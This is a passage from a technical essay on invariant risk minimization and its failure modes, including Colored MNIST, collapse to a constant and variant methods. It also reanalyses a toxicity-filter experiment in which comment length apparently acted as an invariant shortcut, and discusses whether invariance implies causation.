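A small example from 2019 connects ICP with the methods that learn their own features, and *Against All Likelihood* (Lopez-Paz, 2026) still uses it to explain the idea. The example has two features and a numerical label, all with mean zero. The first feature, $X_1$, has variance $v$, which differs between environments. The label $Y$ equals $X_1$ plus independent noise, also of variance $v$. The second feature, $X_2$, equals $Y$ plus independent noise of variance 1. So $X_1$ is a cause of the label and $X_2$ is an effect of it.

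The coefficient for predicting $Y$ from one feature is their covariance divided by the feature's variance. For $X_1$ this is $v/v = 1$ in every environment. The label has variance $2v$, which is also its covariance with $X_2$, and $X_2$ has variance $2v+1$, so the coefficient on $X_2$ is

$$\frac{2v}{2v+1}$$

With both features, the best prediction is a weighted average of two estimates of $Y$. One is $X_1$, with error variance $v$, and the other is $X_2$, with error variance 1. Weighting each by the inverse of its error variance gives

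$$\hat Y = \frac{1}{1+v}\,X_1 + \frac{v}{1+v}\,X_2$$

| Features used | Coefficients at $v=1$ | Coefficients at $v=4$ | Error variance at $v=1$ | Error variance at $v=4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $X_1$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| $X_2$ | 2/3 | 8/9 | 2/3 | 8/9 |
| $X_1$ and $X_2$ | 1/2 and 1/2 | 1/5 and 4/5 | 1/2 | 4/5 |

Only the regression on $X_1$ alone has the same coefficient in both environments. It also has the largest error in both, so ordinary training will not produce it. ERM on equal amounts of data from each environment gives $\frac{2}{7}X_1 + \frac{5}{7}X_2$, with error variances of 0.59 and 0.84.

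Whether relying on $X_2$ is a mistake depends on what changes in new environments. Suppose that in a new environment with $v=1$ the noise in $X_2$ has variance 100. The ERM predictor's error variance rises to about 51, while that of the invariant predictor, $X_1$, stays at 1. But if only $v$ changes, the ERM predictor has the smaller error whenever $v$ is above 5/9. The invariant predictor protects against disturbances to $X_2$ but can have a larger error when none occur.

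ICP would not accept even $X_1$ here. Its coefficient is stable, but the spread of $Y$ around the prediction is not, since the error variance is 1 in one environment and 4 in the other. Knowing the environment therefore still says something about $Y$ after we know $X_1$, and the criterion $Y \perp E \mid X_1$ fails. What stays the same is the average label:

$$\mathbb{E}^e[Y \mid X_1] = X_1 \quad \text{in every environment } e$$

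This weaker condition is enough for invariant risk minimization.

### Learning an invariant representation

Invariant risk minimization (IRM), which four researchers including Lopez-Paz proposed in 2019, drops the list of candidate features. It learns a representation $\Phi$, a function that turns a text into one or more numbers, together with a classifier $w$ that turns those numbers into a prediction. With $R^e$ for the average loss in environment $e$, as before, the problem is

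$$\min_{\Phi,\,w}\ \sum_{e} R^e(w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \in \arg\min_{\bar w} R^e(\bar w \circ \Phi)\ \text{ for every training environment } e$$

Under the constraint, a developer who kept $\Phi$ but refitted the classifier on any single environment could not improve on $w$ there. In the numerical example, a representation that keeps only $X_1$ satisfies the constraint because the best coefficient is the same in every environment. Keeping both features violates it, since the best weights are equal in the first environment but 1/5 and 4/5 in the second.

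Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, show that for the usual losses, with no restriction on $w$, IRM's constraint is equivalent to requiring the average label given the representation to be equal across environments. For star ratings, this is weaker than ICP's criterion, since two environments could both average three stars while opinions are divided in only one. For a label with two classes, the criteria are equivalent, because the average of a 0-or-1 label is the probability of class 1, which determines the whole distribution. Lopez-Paz states that for classifiers trained with cross-entropy, the standard classification loss, IRM without restrictions on $w$ reduces to $Y \perp E \mid \Phi(X)$.

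The difficulty lies in the computation. It is a two-level optimization, in which each candidate $\Phi$ poses a separate inner problem for every environment, and all of these have to be solved before anyone can judge the candidate. The version that people use, IRMv1, avoids the inner problems. It lets $\Phi$ output the final score, fixes the classifier at multiplication by $w=1$, and adds a penalty to the loss:

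$$\min_{\Phi}\ \sum_{e} \Big[ R^e(\Phi) + \lambda\, \big| \nabla_{w \mid w=1} R^e(w \cdot \Phi) \big|^2 \Big]$$

The gradient measures how the loss in environment $e$ would change if someone multiplied every score by a number slightly above 1. If it is positive, the scores are too extreme for that environment, and if it is negative, they are too timid. With half the squared error as the loss, the gradient is

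$$\nabla_{w \mid w=1} R^e(w\cdot\Phi) = \mathbb{E}^e\big[(\Phi(X) - Y)\,\Phi(X)\big]$$

which is zero when the errors have no linear association with the score. The multiplier $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. At $\lambda = 0$ the method is ERM.

For the ERM predictor in the numerical example, the gradient is 0.31 at $v=1$ and $-0.31$ at $v=4$. Shrinking the scores would lower the loss in the first environment, and stretching them would lower it in the second. The two gradients cancel on pooled data, so ordinary training leaves the predictor unchanged. Squaring each gradient before adding them prevents the cancellation. Among scores of the form $aX_1 + bX_2$, only $X_1$ itself and the score that is always zero have zero gradient in both environments.

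Grunenwald and colleagues note that IRMv1, when applied to text classifiers, relies on the assumption that spurious correlations vary across the training environments while the relationships relevant to the task do not.

### Colored MNIST

IRM became well known through an experiment on MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits. The task was to tell digits 0–4 from digits 5–9, but the researchers reversed a random quarter of the labels, so a classifier that recognised every digit would be right only 75% of the time. They then coloured each image red or green. The colour matched the label in 80% of images in one training environment and 90% in the other, but in only 10% of the test images.

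| Training method | Accuracy in training environments | Accuracy on the reversed test |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| ERM on images without colour | 73.5% | 73.0% |

ERM relied on colour, and its accuracy fell far below chance when the correlation between colour and label was reversed. IRM had lower training accuracy than ERM, but its test accuracy was within about six points of that of a model trained without colour.

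The comparison gave IRM an advantage, however. Kamath and colleagues report that the original researchers chose IRM's settings partly by their accuracy on the test environment, which a developer could not do in practice, and chose ERM's arbitrarily. When Kamath and colleagues drew settings at random for both methods, using squared error, IRMv1 still had a clearly lower test loss than ERM. But among those IRMv1 models, the one with the lowest training objective had a higher test loss than a constant prediction. They know of no principled way to choose $\lambda$.

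### A shortcut that incurs no penalty

Kamath and colleagues then reduced Colored MNIST to a label $Y$ and two features, each of which is either 1 or $-1$. The label takes each value with equal probability. In their counterexample, $X_1$ (the digit) matches the label 90% of the time in every environment. $X_2$ (the colour) matches it 80% of the time in one training environment, 75% in the other and 10% in the test environment. They used exact probabilities instead of samples, so the result is not due to limited data.

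The scores below are for $X_1 = 1$. When both features change sign, so does the score. The loss is half the squared error.

| Predictor | Score if $X_2=1$ | Score if $X_2=-1$ | Loss, first training environment | Loss, second training environment | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| IRM, any classifier | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| IRM, linear classifier | 0.96 | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |
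| Always zero | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

IRM with an unrestricted classifier ignores $X_2$, as intended. IRM with a linear classifier, which IRMv1 approximates when $\lambda$ is large, relies on $X_2$ more than ERM does and has a higher test loss.

The zero-gradient condition explains why. Write $p$ for the score when both features equal 1, $q$ for the score when $X_1 = 1$ and $X_2 = -1$, and $\beta$ for the share of texts or images in which $X_2$ disagrees with the label. Setting the gradient to zero gives

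$$(0.9-0.8\beta)\,p^2 + (0.1+0.8\beta)\,q^2 = (0.9-\beta)\,p + (\beta-0.1)\,q$$

This equation has four solutions in both training environments: $p=q=0$, $p=q=0.8$, and two in which $p$ and $q$ are 0.96 and 0.29 in either order. The method selects the one with the lowest training loss, which is $p=0.96$, $q=0.29$. Both sides of the equation are linear in $\beta$, so if they are equal for two values of $\beta$, they are equal for all. Adding more environments, even infinitely many, therefore eliminates none of the four solutions. Kamath and colleagues find that the linear version still selects the wrong solution as long as every added environment has $\beta$ below 0.28. It would select the right one only if the average $\beta$ were between 0.29 and 0.71, so the colour would have to be a poor guide to the label on average.

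The exact invariance criterion would have ruled out this predictor. Where its score is 0.96, the average label is 0.95 in the first training environment, 0.93 in the second and 0 in the test environment. Exact IRM requires the average label at every score to match across environments, because an unrestricted classifier could correct each score separately. A linear classifier can only multiply all scores by the same number, so the errors at 0.96 and 0.29 can offset each other. This makes the gradient zero even in the test environment, where the score of 0.96 is badly wrong.

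The failure affects the confidence of the predictions. All three trained predictors have the same sign as $X_1$, so they are all right 90% of the time in the test environment. A toxicity filter that only compares a score with zero would be unaffected, but one that ranks comments by score would do worse. The failure was also milder in practice than in theory. When Kamath and colleagues trained neural networks on a version of Colored MNIST with these proportions, IRMv1 had about the same test loss as ERM. IRMv1 looked more clearly worse than ERM in a network that processed digit and colour separately, which is closer to the theoretical setting.

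Exact IRM can also fail. Kamath and colleagues constructed a case with two features, each invariant alone but not together, in which the feature that predicts better in training predicts worse in some other environments. The difference in loss is at most 0.03, so this is a smaller concern than the linear shortcut, but it shows that a predictor can satisfy the IRM criterion without having the best worst-case performance.

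### Collapse to a constant

A predictor that scores every text zero has zero gradient on any data. It is normally a poor solution because its loss is high, but with real samples it may be the only one that satisfies the zero-gradient constraint exactly. Kamath and colleagues took three environments in which linear IRM finds the right predictor and changed their proportions slightly, as random sampling would. In one environment, the colour disagreed with the label 10.5% of the time instead of 10%. With the constraint enforced exactly, linear IRM now returned the zero predictor.

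Huh and Baidya (2022), in *The Missing Invariance Principle Found*, observed the same collapse in trained networks. On three image classification tasks, IRMv1 often ended with a loss of 0.69 in both training and test environments. This is $\ln 2$, the loss from always giving each of the two classes a probability of 50%.

Part of the explanation is that the penalty rises steeply around zero. Suppose the score is $\beta x$, where $\beta$ is now the weight on a single feature $x$, and let $a$ be the average of $xY$. For small $\beta$, the loss falls by about $a\beta$ while the penalty adds about $\lambda a^2\beta^2$. The total is lowest near $\beta = 1/(2\lambda a)$, so with $a=0.5$ and $\lambda = 10{,}000$ training can get stuck at a weight of 0.0001. This happens whether the feature is a cause or a shortcut. It would also explain an odd result on the original Colored MNIST, where Huh and Baidya's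 IRMv1 models had a loss of 0.69 everywhere but were right 73% of the time in training and 23% in the test. The scores were almost zero, but their signs apparently still followed the colour.

Huh and Baidya trace IRMv1's problems to its indirect way of comparing environments. With squared error, the zero-gradient condition says that the average of score times label equals the average squared score:

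$$\mathbb{E}^e[\Phi(X)\,Y] = \mathbb{E}^e[\Phi(X)^2]$$

The right-hand side can differ from one environment to the next, so satisfying the equation in each of them does not make anything equal between them. Their alternative, MRI-v1, compares the environments directly and requires

$$\mathbb{E}^{e_1}[\Phi(X)\,Y] = \mathbb{E}^{e_2}[\Phi(X)\,Y]$$

For a linear predictor, this constraint is linear, which leaves a single best solution. They also tried enforcing the constraints with the augmented Lagrangian method. The usual method raises the penalty during training, while this one keeps the penalty moderate and adds a correction that builds up for as long as a constraint is violated. The table shows results on the test environments of Colored MNIST and of a second version in which the digit predicts the label more reliably.

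| Training method | Original: loss | Original: accuracy | Second version: loss | Second version: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 1.44 | 10% | 0.73 | 80% |
| IRMv1, usual penalty | 0.69 | 23% | 0.69 | 52% |
| IRMv1, augmented Lagrangian | 0.69 | 66% | 0.47 | 91% |
| MRI-v1, augmented Lagrangian | 0.64 | 65% | 0.29 | 90% |
| ERM with uninformative colour | 0.58 | 74% | 0.24 | 94% |

Changing how the constraint is enforced restored IRMv1's accuracy, so much of the collapse was due to poor optimization. Changing the constraint itself mainly improved the loss. Huh and Baidya warn that an accurate classifier can still depend on the shortcut, for the same reason as in the two-feature counterexample.

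MRI-v1 makes a demanding assumption of its own, that the label has the same distribution in every environment. The numerical example violates this assumption because the variance of $Y$ is $2v$. For a score $aX_1 + bX_2$, the average of score times label is $v(a+2b)$, which is equal at $v=1$ and $v=4$ only if $a+2b=0$. Any such score is uncorrelated with the label, so the best such score is zero, and MRI-v1 discards the predictor that IRMv1 finds. In text classification, the assumption rules out label shift, such as between a forum where 5% of comments are toxic and one where 30% are.

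### Other repairs

Ahuja, Shanmugam and colleagues (2020), in *Invariant Risk Minimization Games*, removed the restriction to linear classifiers. Each environment has its own classifier, and the prediction is the average of them all. Training updates the classifiers in turn, each to lower the loss in its own environment. This game is at equilibrium when no environment's loss can be lowered by changing its classifier alone. Since changing any one classifier can produce any average, the average at equilibrium must be optimal in every environment, which is IRM's constraint. Ahuja and colleagues prove that the equilibria and the invariant predictors coincide for many classes of classifier, including deep networks. In their experiments the method was at least about as accurate as IRMv1 and varied less between runs. The proof also covers linear classifiers, where the equilibria would include the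 unwanted solutions of the two-feature counterexample, so the game avoids that failure only with a richer class of classifiers.

V-REx penalizes the variance of the average loss across environments instead of using a gradient penalty. *Invariant Gradient Alignment for Robust Reasoning Distillation* (Cheng et al., 2026) describes it as more stable in practice. But a feature's relationship to the label can be the same in every environment while the loss differs. In the numerical example, the invariant predictor, $X_1$, has error variances of 1 and 4, while the ERM predictor, which uses the shortcut, has 0.59 and 0.84. V-REx would therefore penalize the invariant predictor much more heavily.

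Another fix for IRM adds an information bottleneck, a penalty on how much information the representation keeps. According to *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026), a software library for handling shifts between data sources, the bottleneck addresses IRM's failures when the invariant features contain all the information about the label. On one of Huh and Baidya's image tasks, IRM with the bottleneck did significantly worse than MRI-v1.

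Raising $\lambda$ may not remove a shortcut either. In *From Objectives to What Models Learn*, Wang, He and Cui (2026) study small models in which a feature's influence on the prediction is the product of two weights. A penalty with a quadratic term in those weights can bring a shortcut's influence to exactly zero at a finite strength. IRMv1's penalty has no such term. A quartic penalty shrinks the influence as its strength increases but always leaves some of it.

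### The principle without the penalty

In *Against All Likelihood*, Lopez-Paz concedes that the evidence for IRM over ERM was limited. One reason, Lopez-Paz writes, is that a label carries only a few bits of information, so many rules can explain the same labels. Another is that IRM's two-level optimization problem is hard to solve, which led to approximations such as IRMv1. Lopez-Paz keeps the principle, rewords it as "Frame your question so its answer matches across situations", and applies it to language models.

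Lopez-Paz argues that a language model learns which statements are likely, and that likelihood is a poor guide to truth. If a training corpus repeated often enough that Berlin is the capital of France, the model would learn to output that claim, but a person would notice that newspapers, encyclopedias and teachers disagree. Lopez-Paz therefore proposes using contexts as environments. The model first lists perspectives that might affect the answer to a question, such as those of three medical specialists looking at the same symptoms. It then answers from each perspective and extracts what the answers have in common, or abstains if they share nothing. Because the answers include reasoning, the model can compare that too.

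This is a sketch without experiments, and its test is looser than $Y \perp E \mid \Phi(X)$. The original criterion compares a prediction with known labels in each environment, whereas the new procedure compares a model's answers with one another. Lopez-Paz acknowledges that the contexts of a single model are not independent sources and cannot expose an error that runs through its whole training corpus. How to choose the environments also remains an open question, and Lopez-Paz quotes the philosopher Federica Russo as saying that there is no "golden recipe" for it. A model that associates short comments with toxicity in every context it can generate would pass the new test, much as shortness passes the old one on sites A and B.

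## Comment length as an invariant feature: the toxicity experiment

Something like the situation on sites A and B may have happened in a real experiment. In 2020, Adragna and colleagues at the University of Toronto used IRM to try to stop a toxicity filter from treating mentions of minority groups as a sign of toxicity. The IRM filter relied on these mentions less than an ERM filter did. When the researchers looked for the feature it was using instead, they found evidence that it was comment length.

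### How they built the environments

The comments came from the Civil Comments dataset, which Borkan, Dixon and colleagues presented in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (2019). They define toxicity as anything rude, disrespectful or unreasonable that would make someone want to leave a conversation. The dataset contains nearly two million comments, 450,000 of which are also labeled with the identity groups they refer to. According to *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression* (2023), up to ten people rated most comments, and the toxicity score is the share of raters who called the comment toxic. Adragna and colleagues counted scores of 0.5 or more as toxic. About 11% of all comments were toxic, compared with 28% of those about Black people.

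The researchers ran a separate experiment for each of four identities: Black, Muslim, LGBTQ and neurodiverse (comments about mental illness or intellectual disability). Each experiment had two training environments and a test environment, all the same size. In every environment, half the comments were toxic and half mentioned the group, and only the overlap between these halves differed. The mention agrees with the label when a toxic comment mentions the group or a non-toxic one does not. They agreed for 80% of comments in one training environment, 90% in the other and 10% in the test environment. Colored MNIST has the same proportions, but here the researchers produced the correlation by choosing which comments to include, without adding a shortcut to the data.

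Sentence-BERT, a language model, turned each comment into a vector by averaging the vectors it computed for individual words and word pieces. The researchers then trained one logistic regression with ERM and another with IRMv1. Both used L2 regularization, which discourages large weights by adding a multiple of their squares to the loss.

### Accuracy

The table gives average accuracy over ten runs. The training columns use comments from the training environments that the researchers had held back.

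| Identity | Training, ERM | Training, IRM | Test, ERM | Test, IRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 85.3% | 80.6% | 48.2% | 58.1% |
| Muslim | 84.7% | 81.1% | 48.6% | 57.0% |
| LGBTQ | 84.4% | 78.7% | 55.7% | 60.5% |
| Neurodiverse | 83.0% | 80.3% | 63.0% | 62.5% |

IRM was 5 to 10 points more accurate than ERM on the test environment for three identities and no better for the fourth. A filter that used only whether a comment mentioned the identity would be right 85% of the time in training and 10% of the time in the test. To estimate how accurate a filter could be if it ignored the mention, Adragna and colleagues trained a logistic regression on about 26,000 comments that referred to no identity group, half of them toxic. It was right 80.3% of the time. By that rough standard, IRM closed about a third of the gap between ERM's accuracy and 80.3% on comments about Black people.

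The two accuracies together reveal more than either does alone. Call a comment matched if the mention agrees with the label and mismatched if it does not. Each environment mixes the same two kinds of comment in different proportions. If a filter is right on a share $m$ of matched comments and a share $u$ of mismatched ones, then

$$\text{training accuracy} = 0.85\,m + 0.15\,u \qquad \text{test accuracy} = 0.1\,m + 0.9\,u$$

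Solving these equations for the averages across the four identities gives 90% and 50% for ERM, and 84% and 57% for IRM. A filter that ignored the identity mention would do about equally well on both kinds of comment. IRM narrowed the gap from 41 points to 28, so its filter still relied heavily on the mention.

### Fairness

Adragna and colleagues also measured fairness in the test environment with two measures, both comparing comments that mention the group with comments that do not. The equalized odds distance is the average of the gap in false positive rates and the gap in false negative rates. The demographic parity distance is the gap in the share of comments that the filter classifies as toxic. For both measures, zero is the fairest value.

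| Identity | Equalized odds, ERM | Equalized odds, IRM | Demographic parity, ERM | Demographic parity, IRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 49.6 | 29.8 | 10.3 | 2.4 |
| Muslim | 48.8 | 32.5 | 9.8 | 2.0 |
| LGBTQ | 38.2 | 23.6 | 2.3 | 4.3 |
| Neurodiverse | 26.9 | 25.0 | 5.5 | 5.4 |

The smaller equalized odds distances favor IRM, but they are not evidence independent of the accuracy results. If a mention makes the filter more likely to label a comment toxic, for toxic and non-toxic comments alike, the equalized odds distance in this design equals $m-u$, which by the equations above is the fall in accuracy from training to test divided by 0.75. For ERM on comments about Black people, this gives $(85.3-48.2)/0.75 = 49.5$, almost exactly the published figure.

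Demographic parity is a poor measure for this test environment, where only 10% of the comments that mention the group are toxic, compared with 90% of the others. A perfect filter would therefore have a demographic parity distance of 80 points, while a filter that labeled every comment toxic would have a distance of zero. The published distances also seem to be half of what the definition gives. For ERM on comments about Black people, the distance calculated from the accuracies is about 21 points.

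### Adding an identity indicator

IRM might have improved accuracy for some reason unrelated to the mention. To check, Adragna and colleagues added one number to each comment's vector, 1 if the comment mentioned the group and 0 if it did not. This makes the mention easier to detect, so a filter that relies on it should become less accurate in the test environment, while the accuracy of a filter that does not use it should stay the same.

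| Identity | ERM with indicator | Change | IRM with indicator | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 38.8% | −9.4 | 56.0% | −2.1 |
| Muslim | 40.2% | −8.4 | 55.5% | −1.5 |
| LGBTQ | 41.3% | −14.4 | 58.4% | −2.1 |
| Neurodiverse | 47.0% | −16.0 | 56.8% | −5.7 |

ERM lost 12 points on average and IRM lost 3, which is good evidence that IRM's advantage came from relying less on the mention. The result also suggests why ERM had done as well as IRM on neurodiversity. Sentence-BERT's vectors probably did not represent mentions of mental illness clearly enough for ERM to rely on them. Once the indicator added that information, ERM did much worse than IRM.

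### Summed and averaged word vectors

The researchers suspected that IRM was using comment length as an invariant feature. They replaced Sentence-BERT with FastText, which gives every word a fixed vector, and represented each comment either by the sum of its word vectors or by their average. They kept the identity indicator in both versions.

The average is the sum divided by the number of words, so the two vectors point in the same direction. Adragna and colleagues therefore assumed that they have the same meaning and differ only in the information they contain about length. Sums tend to get larger as texts get longer, and *Analysis of Bag-of-n-grams Representation's Properties Based on Textual Reconstruction* (2018) reports the same pattern for embeddings built in a similar way.

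| Comment vector | Training, ERM | Training, IRM | Test, ERM | Test, IRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of word vectors | 84.5% | 80.0% | 56.5% | 62.3% |
| Average of word vectors | 85.1% | 50.0% | 12.0% | 50.0% |

With summed vectors, the results resembled those from Sentence-BERT. With averaged vectors, ERM did almost as badly in the test environment as a filter that used only the mention, and IRM did no better than chance in either setting. The researchers concluded that only the summed vectors contained the invariant feature behind IRM's success, and that comment length was the best candidate. They warned that a filter relying on length would probably work less well on Twitter, which limits the length of posts.

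### Why length could pass

Length could pass the invariance test in this experiment because of how the researchers built the environments. All the comments came from the same dataset, and only the frequency of each combination of toxicity and mention changed. Let $L$ be a comment's length, $Y$ its label and $Z$ the mention. In environment $e$,

$$P^e(L \mid Y) = \sum_{z} P(L \mid Y, Z=z)\, P^e(Z=z \mid Y)$$

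Only the last factor differs between environments. If length is independent of the mention given whether a comment is toxic, then $P(L \mid Y, Z=z)$ is the same with or without a mention, and the sum reduces to $P(L \mid Y)$, which is the same in every environment. Since half the comments are toxic in each environment, $P(Y \mid L)$ is also the same across environments.

As an invented example, suppose that 65% of toxic comments and 40% of non-toxic ones are long. Then

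$$P(\text{toxic} \mid \text{long}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.65}{0.5 \times 0.65 + 0.5 \times 0.40} = 0.62$$

A short comment is toxic 37% of the time in both training environments and in the test environment, even though the correlation between toxicity and the mention reverses in the test environment. The toxicity rate is also constant across environments for comments with insults, capital letters or any other feature that is independent of the mention given the label. The environments therefore contain no information to distinguish length from insults, and IRM can use both.

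Real comments may violate the independence assumption, because a longer comment has more room to mention a group. The next table uses invented numbers to show the share of comments that are long when length depends on both toxicity and whether the comment mentions a group.

| | Mentions the group | Does not mention it |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic | 75% | 55% |
| Not toxic | 50% | 30% |

Now a long comment is toxic 68% of the time in the first training environment, 70% in the second and 54% in the test environment. The two-point difference between the training environments would be easy to miss, but length would lose most of its predictive value in the test environment. Adragna and colleagues do not report comment lengths, so the real data could resemble either example.

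Adding a third training environment with a length limit would show that length is unreliable even in the first example. If all comments in that environment are short and half are toxic, a short comment is toxic 50% of the time instead of 37%. Twitter could supply such an environment. In the abuse datasets that *Neural Character-based Composition Models for Abuse Detection* (2018) uses, tweets average 8 tokens (words or similar units) and Wikipedia comments average 25.

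### Other differences between a sum and an average

The calculation shows that IRM could have used length. The only evidence on whether it did comes from comparing sums with averages, and that comparison does not isolate length because several other things also changed between the two versions.

With averaged vectors, ERM's accuracies of 85.1% and 12.0% imply that it was right on nearly all matched comments and about 2% of mismatched ones, so it almost always followed the identity indicator. A lack of length information probably doesn't explain this, because averaged vectors still reflect which words a comment contains, including insults. Some length information could have been present without affecting accuracy, because the indicator is right 85% of the time and the text changes a prediction only if it outweighs odds of nearly 6 to 1.

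Averaging makes the text features smaller, which may explain why the text had so little influence. In a comment of 50 words, the average is one fiftieth of the sum, so the weights on the text must be 50 times as large to produce the same score. The L2 penalty squares the weights, so it becomes 2,500 times as large. The indicator is 0 or 1 in both versions, so the penalty for relying on it doesn't change. Adragna and colleagues drew the strength of the L2 penalty uniformly at random between 0.00001 and 0.1. About 99% of such draws are above 0.001, so they rarely tried weak penalties that might have allowed large weights.

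Averaging also makes each word count for less in a longer comment. An insult contributes a tenth as much to the average in a 100-word comment as in a 10-word comment, whereas it adds the same amount to a sum regardless of length. If one insult is enough for raters to call a comment toxic, the sum represents the cause of the label better, and it could give higher accuracy even if length did not predict the label.

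The results with summed vectors also seem too good for length alone. They imply that ERM was right on 90% of matched comments and 53% of mismatched ones. In other words, the text overruled the indicator in 53% of cases where the indicator was wrong and in 10% of cases where it was right. A filter that used only the indicator and length would have one length cutoff for comments with a mention and another for comments without one. If length is independent of the mention given the label, at least one of those cutoffs, applied to all comments, would have to classify a share of

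$$\frac{1 + 0.53 - 0.10}{2} \approx 71\%$$

correctly without any other information. In the first invented example, length alone classifies 62.5% correctly, and the researchers' estimate for a classifier with access to the whole text was 80%. It is hard to believe that the number of words provides most of what the words themselves do. The summed vectors probably conveyed some of the content too.

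Averaging the vectors probably hid length from the logistic regression fairly well. Adi and colleagues found that averaged vectors still carry information about length, which could undermine the comparison. But they attribute this mainly to the vectors' magnitude, which a logistic regression cannot compute because it only adds up weighted coordinates.

Sentence-BERT also averages its word vectors, but it computes each one from the whole comment. Information about comment length may therefore survive the averaging, which it cannot do with FastText's fixed vectors. Length could then explain why IRM still beat ERM with Sentence-BERT.

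A simple, direct test would be to measure how well length alone predicts the label in each environment, and how closely the IRM filter's scores follow length among comments with the same label. Adragna and colleagues published their code, so others could still run this test.

### IRM's 50%

With averaged vectors, IRM probably collapsed to a constant prediction. Its test accuracy was 50.0% with a standard deviation of 0.0. A constant prediction would score exactly 50.0% on every run because exactly half the test comments are toxic, whereas random guessing would vary slightly. IRM's training accuracy varied by 1.5 points, as expected if the held-back comments were not perfectly balanced.

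IRM should collapse to a constant prediction if the averaged vectors contain no invariant feature, so this result is compatible with the researchers' explanation. But IRM can always choose a constant prediction in this experiment. As Patel notes, a constant representation is invariant exactly when the label's distribution is the same in every environment, as it is in these balanced environments. The penalty may also have been too strong. Adragna and colleagues drew its multiplier uniformly between 100 and 1,000,000, so about 99% of draws were above 10,000, where IRMv1 can get stuck near zero even when a useful feature is present.

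The researchers made collapse even more likely by choosing the model settings with the highest combined accuracy on training and test data. If combined accuracy is a simple average, a filter that follows the indicator scores $(85+10)/2 = 47.5\%$, while a constant prediction scores 50%. So when the text contributes little, this rule favours a collapsed IRM model over one that relies on the mention.

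### Choosing settings with the test environment

Using test data to choose settings also affects the main results. For each method, Adragna and colleagues tried 50 random combinations of settings, such as the learning rate and the strength of the penalties. They discarded any that led to overfitting on the training data and kept the one with the best combined accuracy.

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020) calls this practice oracle selection. It accepts such results for methods that do not specify how to choose settings, provided that researchers disclose the practice and limit access to the test data. Adragna and colleagues did both, and one reason they gave for using oracle selection was comparability with Colored MNIST. *WOODS* (2022) similarly says that the practice is never valid in real applications but can reveal how a method behaves. According to *Rethinking the Evaluation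 Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023), oracle selection can raise accuracy more when there is only one test environment, as there was here.

ERM and IRM had the same number of attempts, so IRM did not do better because it had more of them. Some IRM settings can beat the best ERM settings found, but the accuracies do not show that anyone could identify those IRM settings without seeing the test environment.

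### Whether length can cause a toxic label

Adragna and colleagues write that comment length "is clearly not a cause of toxicity". This is reasonable if toxicity means how rude a comment is, since adding polite sentences to a polite comment does not make it rude. But the filter predicts whether at least half of the raters called the comment toxic, and length could influence that directly.

For example, suppose that each rater has a 70% chance of calling a short comment with an insult toxic, but only a 50% chance of calling a long comment with the same insult toxic, because some raters skim long comments. If a comment is labeled toxic when at least five of ten independent raters call it toxic, the short comment gets the label 95% of the time and the long one 62%. The insult is the same in both, so length is a parent of the label. Length could also have the opposite effect, because the definition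 of toxicity depends on whether a comment would make someone leave the conversation, and a long rant might do so when a brief complaint would not.

The researchers accept that raters can respond to more than rudeness, and cite evidence that raters are more likely to call comments involving certain demographic groups toxic. I expect any direct effect of length to be small compared with the effect of what a comment says, but their experiment cannot test this because it never changes length while holding content fixed, and fixed content is itself hard to define. Their warning about Twitter does not depend on whether length is a cause, because length cannot do much to distinguish toxic comments from harmless ones where nearly all comments are short.

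No direct replication seems to have appeared. In the closest later work, Grunenwald and colleagues varied the relationship between length and label across the training environments and found that IRM then relied on length much less than ERM did.

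## From invariant to causal: the argument and its premises

Comment length may have passed as invariant in the toxicity experiment without causing anything. Anyone who took its stability as a sign of causation would be relying on the following argument:

1. If a feature causes the label, its relationship with the label stays the same when other things change.
2. This feature's relationship with the label stayed the same.
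3. Therefore this feature causes the label.

The conclusion doesn't follow, because the first statement is only about causes and doesn't rule out other features being just as stable. This is the fallacy of affirming the consequent. The same reasoning would show that everyone with a fever has malaria, since malaria causes fevers.

The argument becomes valid if we add the premise that a feature that did not cause the label would have changed its relationship with the label in at least one of these environments. This premise is about the environments, so the feature's stability is not evidence for it. The first statement also holds only if no environment changes how the label arises. If one site had stricter raters, for example, even the relationship between insults and the label could look unstable. And because invariance is a property of sets of features, the candidates must include all of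 the label's direct causes.

Even without proof, passing the test can be evidence. How strong it is depends on the ratio

$$\frac{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{cause})}{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{not a cause})}$$

If causes always pass the invariance test and nine in ten non-causes would fail it in the given environments, passing multiplies the odds that a feature is a cause by ten. In the toxicity experiment, any feature that was independent of the mention given the label would pass whether or not it was a cause, so passing does not change the odds that such a feature is a cause.

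### Changes of value and changes of law

Whether invariance indicates causation also depends on what kind of change the relation holds under. *Two theorems on invariance and causality* (Cartwright, 2003) studies this for systems in which linear equations fix every quantity exactly. As an invented example, suppose that a thread's heat $h$ determines its number of insults, $r = 2h$, and its number of mentions of a group, $s = 3h$. Then $s = 1.5r$ in every thread, although insults do not cause mentions. As long as only the values change and the laws stay the same, every true equation is invariant, so invariance cannot distinguish causes from joint effects of a common cause.

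Now suppose a site blocks all insults, which replaces the law $r = 2h$ with $r = 0$. Heated threads still contain mentions, so $s = 1.5r$ fails. Cartwright proves that invariance under changes of this second kind does indicate causation. A true equation states a correct causal law exactly when it still holds whatever values its right-hand variables take in this way, one at a time or together. Natural variation of the right kind is enough, and deliberate manipulation can fail if another cause happens to change at the same time.

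A similar distinction applies to comments, although their labels are not deterministic. The environments in the toxicity experiment differed only in which comments they included, whereas a character limit would change the process that determines comment length.

Kawalec (2013), in *Cartwright’s Approach to Invariance under Intervention*, disputes parts of this result, arguing that some causally correct equations are not invariant. Kawalec also argues that the step from invariance to causation relies heavily on modelling assumptions that are hard to check and that researchers often support with evidence from elsewhere. Cartwright acknowledges a related difficulty. The difference between a change of value and a change of law is clear in theory, but she does not know how to tell which one a real experiment produces.

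### Which sets of features pass

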